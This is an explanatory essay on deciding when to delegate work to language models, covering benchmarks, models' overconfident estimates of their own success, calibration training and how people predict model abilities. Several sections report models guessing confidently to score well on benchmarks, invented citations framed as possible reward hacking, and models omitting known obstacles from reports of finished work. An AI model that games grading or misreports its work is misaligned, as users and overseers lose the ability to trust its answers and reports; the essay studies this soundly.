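The accountant in Kraków can separate these problems by asking the same 25 tax questions in Polish and in English. If the model gets 20 right in English and 12 in Polish, it has the knowledge but uses it less reliably in Polish, and asking in English may be enough. If it gets 12 right in both, it probably can't recall the law in either language, and the accountant should supply the text of the law. A better score in Polish would suggest that the model learned the rules from Polish sources and can't easily recall them in English.

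### Law as a test case

Recalling legal facts is only a small part of legal work. Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs with tasks from the legal software company Harvey, has 120 private assignments in 24 practice areas. The model receives source documents and a detailed brief and has to produce finished work. Three judges grade the work against a list of criteria, and it passes only if it meets all of them. Version 1.1 also checks the work against the source documents, so a memo that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit.

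OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra more than doubled the pass rate of Claude Fable 5.2 at about a sixth of the cost. A version configured for lawyers did better still. This comparison is valuable to a law firm choosing between the two models, though it comes from the maker of one of them. The ratio is less useful for deciding whether to delegate at all, because a pass rate could double from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%.

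The strict pass mark suits a client who will rely on a memo without checking it. For a lawyer who will edit the memo anyway, one that misses a single criterion may be almost as useful as one that passes, so the pass rate understates the model's usefulness. A tax lawyer can learn little about tax work from the overall figure, and the scores for individual areas of practice are imprecise because, with an average of only five assignments per area, one result moves a score by about 20 points.

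In medicine, R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* describes a review of more than 500 clinical AI studies. Nearly half used exam-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data. A doctor reading about a high score should first find out which kind of test produced it.

### How search and tools change coverage

GPT-6.2 Astra leads a legal benchmark that gives no credit for material hallucinations, but it guesses on 59% of the factual questions in AA-Omniscience that it can't answer correctly. The two results are compatible because only the legal assignments come with documents.

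A model that can look things up still needs stored knowledge to recognise what to search for. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about MCP for Supabase, a database service. A model that has never learned that MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, may explain something else.

A model also has to recognise when to search. Suppose that models A and B from the earlier example get a search tool and use it only where they would otherwise have abstained, and that each search leads to the right answer 80% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. B now gets about 87 of the 100 questions right, despite starting with less knowledge, while A gets about 73 because it never searches for the 24 facts it has wrong. This advantage mostly disappears if the product searches before every answer, so a developer with a model like A should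 consider making the search compulsory.

Using tools also makes results vary between runs. AA-AnalystAgent has models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions. It was right at most four times out of five on each of the others, so its average success rate per attempt was between 62.5% and 92.5%. Even the top of that range is barely above the 92% at which a user in the 60-minute example could stop checking.

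### Predicting success from a task's demands

No benchmark contains most of the tasks that people delegate, so users have to generalise from tasks that are similar in some respects. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou and colleagues, presents a systematic way to do this. They rate each task on 18 scales for the thinking and knowledge it demands. Zero means that the task makes practically no demand of that kind, and 5+ means that the demand exceeds the highest level in the rating guide. The ratings depend on what a fully competent person or system would need to answer, rather than on which tasks current models fail.

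Applying the scales to existing tests produced a collection called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), its first version contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, with 18 ratings per question. The ratings can show what a benchmark measures. For instance, a supposed test of reasoning might mostly require specialist knowledge.

To build a model's profile, researchers plot how often it succeeds at each level of a scale. They define its ability on that scale as the level at which it succeeds about half the time. A separate program, called an assessor, learns from the ratings and past results to predict whether the model will succeed on a task it hasn't attempted. Zhou and colleagues report high predictive power on unseen questions, including those from tasks and benchmarks not in the assessor's training data.

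A profile can also suggest why a task is likely to fail. Suppose a tax question requires level 4 knowledge and level 2 reasoning, and the model has level 3 knowledge and level 5 reasoning. The likely problem is knowledge, so pasting in the statute should help more than raising the effort setting. If the model had level 5 knowledge and level 3 reasoning, the statute would make little difference.

ADeLe's general scales may miss local gaps that matter to the accountant. A Polish VAT question and an American sales tax question could be equally demanding for a competent expert and get the same ratings, although the model's training data probably contains far more text about American tax. Because ADeLe consists of written test questions, it is also a less certain guide to long assignments with tools. It seems most promising for a developer with thousands of varied requests to sort, who could send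 the ones with a low predicted success rate to a person.

### Building a small test set

An individual user will usually learn more by testing the model on a few dozen of their own past tasks. An accountant, for example, could choose unpublished tasks from the firm's files and write down the correct answers before running the model. The test should include awkward cases roughly as often as they come up in practice. Adding a few questions that are unanswerable from the information given will show whether the model abstains or guesses.

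How many tasks the test needs depends on the decision. In the 60-minute example, delegating with a check is worthwhile if the model's success rate is above 33%, and seven successes out of ten are enough to be fairly confident (at the usual 95% level) that it is. Skipping the check requires a success rate above 92%, and to be equally confident of that, the accountant would need 36 successes in a row, or 57 out of 58. Ten tasks can therefore be enough to justify delegating with a check, but they are too few to justify skipping it.

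If the work includes distinct kinds of task, such as questions on VAT rates and questions on cross-border services, each kind needs its own success rate, because a combined rate can hide poor performance on one of them.

The trial should use the same product, effort setting and tools as the real work. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a blog post on reading published scores, describes a score as the combined result of the model, its settings, the software around it and the grading method. Changing any of these can change the score, often by a lot. Running ten of the tasks five times each will also show whether the model gives the same answer every time.

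Short factual answers are easy to mark as right, wrong or abstained. For a memo or a report, the accountant can list in advance the points it must contain and the errors that would make it unusable, much as the judges do for LAB-AA. If another model does the marking, the accountant should mark a sample by hand and compare the results. Jackson and colleagues chose their grading model by comparing several candidates with human graders.

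The accountant can reuse the same questions whenever the developer releases a new version of the model, provided they update the answers when the law changes. Writing 50 questions at five minutes each takes a little over four hours. At a success rate of 85%, delegating a task and checking the result saves 31 minutes per task compared with doing it by hand, so the accountant would recover that time after about eight tasks.

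## Models' own estimates of whether they will succeed

A trial on past tasks gives the accountant an average success rate, but the next task may be much easier or harder than average. The model can read the next task, so it might be able to estimate its chance of success on that one, and asking for an estimate takes almost no effort. If the model is well calibrated, the accountant can use its estimate directly in the threshold rule. Even if the estimates are too high, the accountant can still use them to rank tasks, as long as the model gives higher estimates to the tasks it can do.

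### How far the predictions miss

Barkan and colleagues, who ran the experiment with coding contracts, also asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. The models had to predict without a reasoning trace so that they couldn't solve the task there first. Every model overestimated its success rate. More capable Claude models overestimated by less, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

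Kaddour and colleagues used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines of code across about four files. One agent did the work, and a second agent running on the same model estimated its chances of success. Before the work began, the second agent could read the code and its history but not run or change anything.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested models on terminal tasks, such as configuring a system or repairing a code repository by typing commands. The researchers compared GLM-5.2, a very large open-weight model, with Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further for terminal work. Each model saw only the task description and estimated its chance of success as a number between 0 and 1. The researchers averaged five estimates per task and compared the average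 with the model's success rate over repeated attempts.

The table shows the models' average predictions, made before starting any work. TBLite is the easier of the two terminal benchmarks. For both, the predicted rate is the actual rate plus the published gap.

| Model | Tasks | Predicted success | Actual success | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Pro | 99% | 22% | 77 |
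| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 64% | 27% | 37 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | SWE-bench Pro | 70% | 35% | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63% | 22% | 41 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 80% | 42% | 38 |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 56% | 32% | 24 |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 77% | 55% | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 77% | 62% | 15 |
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 86% | 73% | 13 |

The gap between predicted and actual success varies too much between models for a user to correct every model's estimates by the same amount. On one terminal task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on models' self-assessment, describes smaller models as overconfident in general and larger ones as overconfident on difficult tasks, which fits these results fairly well.

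Users who believe overconfident predictions can lose time by delegating. When the second Gemini agent saw the finished code, its average prediction was 77%. A user in the 60-minute example who believed this would expect to gain about 26 minutes per task by delegating and checking, but would lose about seven. The earlier prediction of 99% is above the 92% cut-off for skipping the check, so a user who believed it would delegate without checking. That user would expect to gain 57 minutes per task but would lose 174.

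### Sorting tasks by confidence

A model that overestimates its chance of success by the same amount on every task can still correctly rank the tasks by how likely it is to succeed. On the Python tasks, most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested had discrimination scores above 0.5, the score expected from guessing, though newer and larger models generally did no better.

In the SWE-bench Pro experiment, predictions made before the work had discrimination scores of 0.64 for Claude, 0.62 for GPT and 0.53 for Gemini. Gemini's estimates were nearly all so close to 100% that there was little to rank. The scores are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks, and the plausible range for GPT is 0.50 to 0.75. Suvarna and colleagues don't report discrimination scores, so Qwen3.5-9B's estimates could still put the tasks in a useful order despite a gap of 41 points.

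Even weak discrimination has some value, because a user can choose tasks by how the model ranks them, even if its predicted probabilities are inaccurate. Suppose GPT-5.2 Codex succeeds on 35% of tasks, and a user who checks all its output gains an average of one minute per task. If the user delegates only the half of the tasks with the highest predictions, a discrimination score of 0.62 would raise the success rate on those tasks to roughly 43% and the average gain to about six minutes per task. A score of 0.85 would raise them to about 59% and 15 minutes. These estimates assume that confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for successes and failures.

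A model can earn more by becoming more cautious, without getting better at predicting which tasks it will fail. In the contract experiment, each model received nine offers in a row and was shown the result of each one it accepted. Half the tasks were within its ability, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while a perfect predictor would earn 50 cents per offer. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. Its predictions were no better at separating successes from failures, but it had started to decline the offers it was least confident about, which were already somewhat more likely to fail. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. Even after repeated failures, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

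### Estimates during and after the work

Models' estimates often don't improve once they start a task, even though they should then know more about it. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked for a new estimate after every tool call, such as opening a file or running a command. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models at first got better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, because their confidence rose quickly on the ones they went on to complete. Their confidence then gradually rose on the failing tasks too, and they became worse at telling the two apart than they had been at the start. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

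Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell during the work, but the drop was a poor sign of failure. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success went from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate of 27%. Its confidence fell more on successful runs (46 points on average) than on failed ones (38 points), so a user who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have lost many successful runs.

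Seeing the finished work may even make the estimates worse. For all three models, the estimates separated successes from failures less well after the work than before it, though each difference is small enough to be due to chance. One agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, it gave a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of an internal setting. The finished code looked sensible, and the agent raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed. Across the whole experiment, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

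Asking the reviewing agent to find bugs, rather than judge whether the code was correct, lowered its confidence by up to 15 points. On a fix for a library catalogue, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance that the code was correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave 25%, because it noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field. The new instruction also seemed to help Claude and Gemini tell good code from bad, but it lowered GPT's confidence equally on both. Looking for bugs more than doubled the cost, from $0.23 to $0.52 per task, but it also gives the user a list of suspected faults, which can shorten the check.

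Small models are particularly poor reviewers. On one terminal task, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes when only one was.

### Scoring a stated probability

The Brier score is the standard way to grade a stated probability. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Suppose a model's true chance of success on a task is 70%. If it states 70%, it scores 0.09 when it succeeds and 0.49 when it fails, for an average of

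0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Stating 50% or 90% would average 0.25, and stating 100% would average 0.30. In general, if the true chance is p and the model states q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model's stated estimate doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so an honest estimate gets the best score. This depends on squaring the difference. If the penalty were the plain difference, a model with a 70% chance of success would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%, so it would score best by exaggerating.

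A user could also ignore the model's estimates and use its average success rate for every task. For Gemini, which succeeded on 22% of tasks, this would score 0.17, while its estimates scored 0.77 before the work and 0.65 after it. The average would also have scored better than the estimates from GPT (0.23 against 0.33 before the work) and Claude (0.20 against 0.34). Even GLM-5.2, the best calibrated model in the table, scored 0.21 on TBLite, where its average would have scored 0.20. A user who has run a small trial can therefore make better predictions from the success rate in that trial than from these models' raw estimates. The estimates are still useful if they rank the tasks well, but the user would have to correct them.

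### Correcting estimates with past results

The simplest way to correct a model's estimates is to record how often it succeeds. Suppose the accountant finds that the model succeeded on 28 of the 40 tasks to which it gave about 90%. "90%" should then count as about 70%, with a plausible range of 55% to 82%. Someone who can't check the output probably shouldn't accept it now, because 70% is below the 80% threshold for accepting it unchecked.

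With more data, a developer can use Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve relating stated confidence to observed success. Researchers often judge the result by calibration error. They group predictions with similar confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT's estimates of its finished work, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The bug-hunting prompt reduced it only to 0.30.

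Rescaling normally leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, so GPT's discrimination would still be a weak 0.58. For a model like Gemini, which gave almost every task nearly 100%, rescaling would change nearly every estimate to about 22%. That figure is accurate and would, on average, save the user from a bad decision, but the user would learn no more from it than from the trial.

A correction also has to hold for new work, and the terminal results are mildly encouraging on this point. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate roughly halved between the easier and the harder benchmark, but its overconfidence grew only from 38 to 41 points. Subtracting the 38 points measured on the first benchmark from the model's predictions on the second would have left them about three points too high on average. However, the two benchmarks had similar kinds of task, and a correction learned on VAT questions might not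 work for contracts.

### Asking more than once

Users can also ask the same question several times and compare the answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, gave three different wrong dates. Two random guesses at a birthday match about one time in 365, so agreement on a date is good evidence that the model isn't guessing at random. Random guesses on a yes-or-no question match half the time, so agreement is much weaker evidence.

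In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers for all four models but also removed some right ones.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and the comparison removes five right answers and 15 wrong ones. In the 60-minute example, a user who can't check the answers goes from losing 30 minutes per question to gaining three minutes. On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, the model's score drops from 70% to 65%.

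Comparing a model's repeated answers can reveal guesses, but not mistakes it makes consistently. A model that learned an old Polish tax threshold may give it every time. The results of long tasks are harder to compare, because two programs can look quite different and both work. Different models can also agree on forecasts that are mostly wrong. Before the work began, the three models in the SWE-bench Pro experiment agreed on whether an attempt would pass or fail for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. In nearly all the wrong predictions, the models expected the attempt to pass.

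### Training models to give honest probabilities

Developers can also build calibration into training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer questions and state its confidence q. Its reward was

correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. If the model states its true chance p of being right, it earns p² on average, so it also pays to find the answer most likely to be right.

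Some other penalties for dishonest probabilities can make a certainly wrong answer score better than one that may be right. A logarithmic penalty, for example, also favours honesty but has no upper limit. If a correct answer earns one point, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and says so would average about −0.19. It would score zero by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

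A calibration figure means little without the success rate. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports on a small model trained on mathematics with a Brier reward. Its calibration error (0.006) and discrimination (0.98) were excellent, but it solved only 0.13% of the test problems.

Damani's group avoided this. They trained the model on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They then tested it on more questions of this kind and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

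| Training | Calibration error, same kind of question | Discrimination, same kind | Calibration error, new kinds | Discrimination, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward reduced accuracy little, if at all. The model got 62.1% of the familiar kind of question right, against 63.0% with the ordinary reward, and did slightly better on the new kinds. Discrimination carried over almost completely to the new kinds, but calibration only partly. This is better for users than the reverse, because they can correct poor calibration with a few dozen results of their own but can't correct poor discrimination that way. Still, the discrimination score of 0.68 is just below the range of 0.70 to 0.85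 that Yona and colleagues found in published results on realistic factual questions.

### Training agents to predict their own failure

An agent's confidence in its current step is less useful than its confidence in the final result. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B in a text-based simulation of household chores, where it succeeded in about 20% of attempts. The agent stated its confidence at every step and was rewarded according to how well each figure matched the outcome of the whole attempt. Four versions of this training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12.

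Much of that improvement came from learning that failure was the usual outcome. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, in an environment where about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Failed attempts run longer, so they contribute more steps. The agent's ability to distinguish successful from failed attempts over the first three steps improved more modestly, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

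Hathidara then separated two skills that this score combines. The agent had become quicker to recognise tasks it would fail, even at the first step, but no better at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task. The first skill helps a user decide what to delegate, while the second would help them decide whether to accept a result or run the task again. The second skill did improve early in the task in another simulation, TextWorld, but only after training there, so the result is not evidence that the skill carries over between settings.

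The untrained agent was better at sorting whole tasks by their chance of success than its poor calibration suggested. It succeeded on 56% of the quarter of tasks where it was most confident, against 20% of all tasks. In the 60-minute example, delegating and checking every task would lose eight minutes per task, while delegating only that quarter would save about 13 minutes per delegated task. Training improved this sorting only a little. A developer with an overconfident agent might therefore record its confidence and results before paying for training.

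*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes another limit of the training, which is that it teaches a model only about the confidence values it happens to produce. If a model nearly always states 90% or more, it gets little practice at using 40%. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reward based on coverage, the share of questions a model can answer within a set limit on risk. Coverage is closer to the user's problem than the average squared error used in the Brier reward, and removing the Brier reward made little difference or helped.

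### Why models guess

Many models still guess confidently when they are unsure, even though it seems possible to train them to give honest probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes this to the way benchmarks grade answers. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would average a tenth of a point by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper's survey graded answers as either right or wrong, and developers choose and tune their models partly by such scores.

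Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it attempted almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. A customer who picked o4-mini for its higher accuracy would get many more false answers.

Some errors start earlier, in pre-training. A model learns patterns there, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from pre-training will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could still abstain on these, but according to the theory, the grading leads it to answer anyway. There is some evidence for this. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement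 learning and less so afterwards. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with rewards only for right answers, its stated confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones at all.

The theory suggests stating the penalty in the question as a remedy. Kalai and colleagues tried this with the same four models, which abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. When a wrong answer lost three or nine times as many points as a right one earned, all four models scored below zero, worse than if they had abstained on every question. Fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were therefore right at the lower penalty, and fewer than 90% at the higher one. The accountant can put the stakes in the prompt, but shouldn't expect that to be enough. Adding the comparison of two answers improved the scores at every penalty.

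*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that a model may give a false answer because it can't retrieve the fact or because training rewarded it for answering anyway, and that the theory includes both causes without separating them by experiment. The paper presents its own study of invented citations as a complement to the theory, not a correction. The test with stated penalties doesn't separate the two causes either, because the four models may have had a habit of guessing or may have been unable to tell which of their answers were wrong.

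Benchmarks also can't be the whole explanation, because all developers face much the same ones and their models differ greatly in how often they guess. Three of the four researchers behind the theory worked at OpenAI, which has some interest in blaming benchmarks that the whole industry uses. That doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, and the proposed fix would take benchmark designers very little effort. But a developer that wanted its model to abstain more could train it to do so without waiting for them.

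### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both cover uncertainty. In April 2026, Kalai and colleagues summarised the position in OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, as preferring a right answer to no answer and no answer to a wrong one. They call this ranking vague because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is. A model that abstains below 10% confidence and one that abstains below 95% would both be consistent with it, but only the second would suit someone who can't check the output. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency.

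In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence. It also asks Claude to meet the standards of a good professional, such as being honest about what it did and didn't do and knowing the limits of its expertise. These requirements go further than a ranking of answers because they apply to long pieces of work as well as single facts. They don't include a numerical target that an outsider could test.

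Evidence on whether models follow the companies' current documents is indirect. In the test with stated penalties, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave too many wrong answers for the stakes, but both models predate those documents. In AA-Omniscience, which is more recent, models are told that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, which matches the lower half of OpenAI's ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 still gave wrong answers at high rates, which suggests that neither company has got the behavior it asks for. The models may not be ignoring the instruction, though, since a model that wrongly expects to be right would also answer.

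A fairer test would use the kinds of task people delegate, require a probability with every answer, and measure calibration and discrimination separately. It would also have to cover models' reports of finished work. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from such reports. A user who asks such a model how confident it is should also ask what it failed to do or couldn't verify, and compare the answer with the record of its tool use.

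## How people predict what a model can do

Most people who delegate a task to a model guess how it will do from the questions they have seen it answer. They have no test results and don't ask the model how likely it is to succeed. For example, an accountant who saw the model handle a VAT return well last week may give it a question about cross-border services this week. Several experiments have measured how people make this guess and how often it is wrong.

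### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each person how the model answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and literature, and the survey produced 18,972 of these judgments. The human generalization function is the rule that links what a person has seen a model do to what they expect it to do elsewhere.

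For most random pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. Seeing a model answer a question about a sitcom, for example, shouldn't change anyone's view of its arithmetic. So the researchers ran the survey in stages and used the results of each stage to pick pairs that were more likely to change people's minds.

They estimated the function by training BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict whether a person would revise their estimate. BERT's input was both questions and whether the first answer was right. On 492 new pairs it scored 0.81, where guessing scores 0.5, while a formula that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. People therefore generalise in fairly regular ways. They also revise their estimates more often after mistakes than after successes. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right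 one.

These habits are consistent, but they can still mislead people. Llama-2 70B answered a question about income and saving correctly but got a short sum wrong. It also solved a puzzle about footballers swapping positions but failed an almost identical one. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

### How a better model can serve users worse

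Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn before multivariable.

Suppose a user has 60 problems in arithmetic, 20 in single-variable calculus and 20 in multivariable calculus. One model can solve only the arithmetic problems. A second can also solve the multivariable problems, but not the single-variable ones. The user soon notices that the first model can't do calculus and gives it only the arithmetic. With the figures from the 60-minute example, this saves 3,600 minutes without any checking. The user then sees the second model solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do the easier kind too, and delegates all 100 problems. The 80 successes save 4,800 minutes, but the 20 unnoticed failures lose the user the same amount,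 so delegating saves no time overall.

If users spent 20 minutes checking each of the stronger model's answers, it would save them 2,800 minutes, which is still less than the weaker model saves. Without checks, the stronger model is better only if its extra successes outnumber its unforeseen failures by more than four to one, because each failure wastes four times as much time as a success saves. A user who knew about the gap in single-variable calculus would save 4,800 minutes.

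Vafa and colleagues prove that a reversal like this is possible for any two models where one can answer everything the other can, as long as neither is always right or always wrong. To find out how often it happens, they used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight real models on how well their successes and failures matched what people would expect. GPT-4 scored best for users who delegate when they think success is more than 50% likely and for users who require 90%. For users who require 99%, it scored worst, at 0.379, against 0.392 for the much weaker Alpaca.

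That last comparison is weak evidence. At 99%, the score is roughly people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong, so the difference between GPT-4 and Alpaca is about one percentage point. The comparison also depends on simulated beliefs and a sample of 500 pairs. In the 60-minute example, a user who can't check the output needs 80% confidence, and GPT-4 would probably still have come first at that level. It seems more important that people would have given all eight models around a 60% chance of success on the questions they got wrong.

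### Expecting models to find the same things hard

The user in the calculus example assumed that a model able to do hard problems can do easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. They gave an early version of ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems and measured the difficulty of each by how many people got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, and its success was unrelated to human difficulty. But 911 participants, who earned a bonus for accurate predictions, expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest. They also lost more confidence when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

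In a second experiment, 117 people each decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw the result each time. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people succeeded 78% of the time on the easy ones and 23% on the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to give the AI only the hard problems. At the end, 34% of participants still gave the AI every problem when it had a name and a chatty manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box".

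This mistake had a fairly small effect. Over the final 20 tasks, the best policy would average 14.4 successes, and using the AI for everything would average 13.2. Someone who gave up on the AI because it failed at easy problems, and used people for everything, would average only 10.1.

Dreyfuss and Raux found signs of that second mistake among about 900 current and expecting parents. The parents saw useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. Some answers misunderstood the question as a person might, while others misunderstood it in strange ways, much like answering a question about car seats with advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the more understandable errors, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so the strange errors made parents less likely to choose a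 good tool.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected a similar result but didn't find it. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Errors on simple diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

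Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of errors if it is easy to see, as it was here. Some participants may also have learned the pattern and bid low on simple diagrams and high on complex ones, which could cancel out in the average. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

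The bids also changed surprisingly little. For someone who cares only about average earnings, a bid of $0.27 implies a 54% chance of success, and $0.21 implies 42%. The tool's success rate in the demonstration dropped much further, from 90% to 50%. But participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may have bid low because they doubted their instructions or disliked the effort.

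People seem to find it hard to form separate expectations for each of an AI's abilities. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI's abilities to be closely correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

### Failures on easy tasks

Expecting models to do well on easy tasks is risky because they sometimes fail at them. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024) that tasks people consider easier were generally easier for models too, unlike the mathematics problems in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment. But they found no range of easy tasks where users could safely rely on the models, even the larger ones with more training in following instructions.

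Newer models still make mistakes on simple questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed mislabelled and ambiguous questions from a set of simple benchmarks. Those questions accounted for most of the apparent errors on most of the benchmarks, but almost every leading model still made real mistakes on almost every benchmark.

A model can also succeed at one request and fail at another that looks the same to the user. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), GPT-5 followed word-count instructions 96% of the time, but only 88% when it also had to handle near-identical versions of each request. The smaller Qwen3-32B fell from 83% to 40%. A model can even fail when given the same job again. *Beyond accuracy* gave twelve models a medical assessment job three times, and several that were flawless on one run failed completely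 on another. One good answer is therefore weaker evidence than the people in Vafa and colleagues' survey probably assumed.

Human judgments of difficulty can still help predict where a model will succeed. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether models could predict the results of scientific experiments. They did better on predictions that people had rated as easier and more feasible, while the models' own confidence was a poor guide to which predictions were right. If an accountant finds a tax question tricky, that may likewise be a good reason to check the model's answer, though the model may also be wrong on questions that seem easy.

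These newer studies measure how models fail, not whether people anticipate the failures, so they don't establish whether users' expectations have improved since 2024. Expectations can also be too low. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finnish in which the model did well partly because the judges underestimated what a language model could do in Finnish. A Polish user with similar doubts might never try a model that would have been good enough.

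### Judging an answer by how it sounds

Once the model has answered, the user can also judge the answer itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 participants could do this with answers from three models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant read 40 answers with the model's explanations and estimated the chance that each was right.

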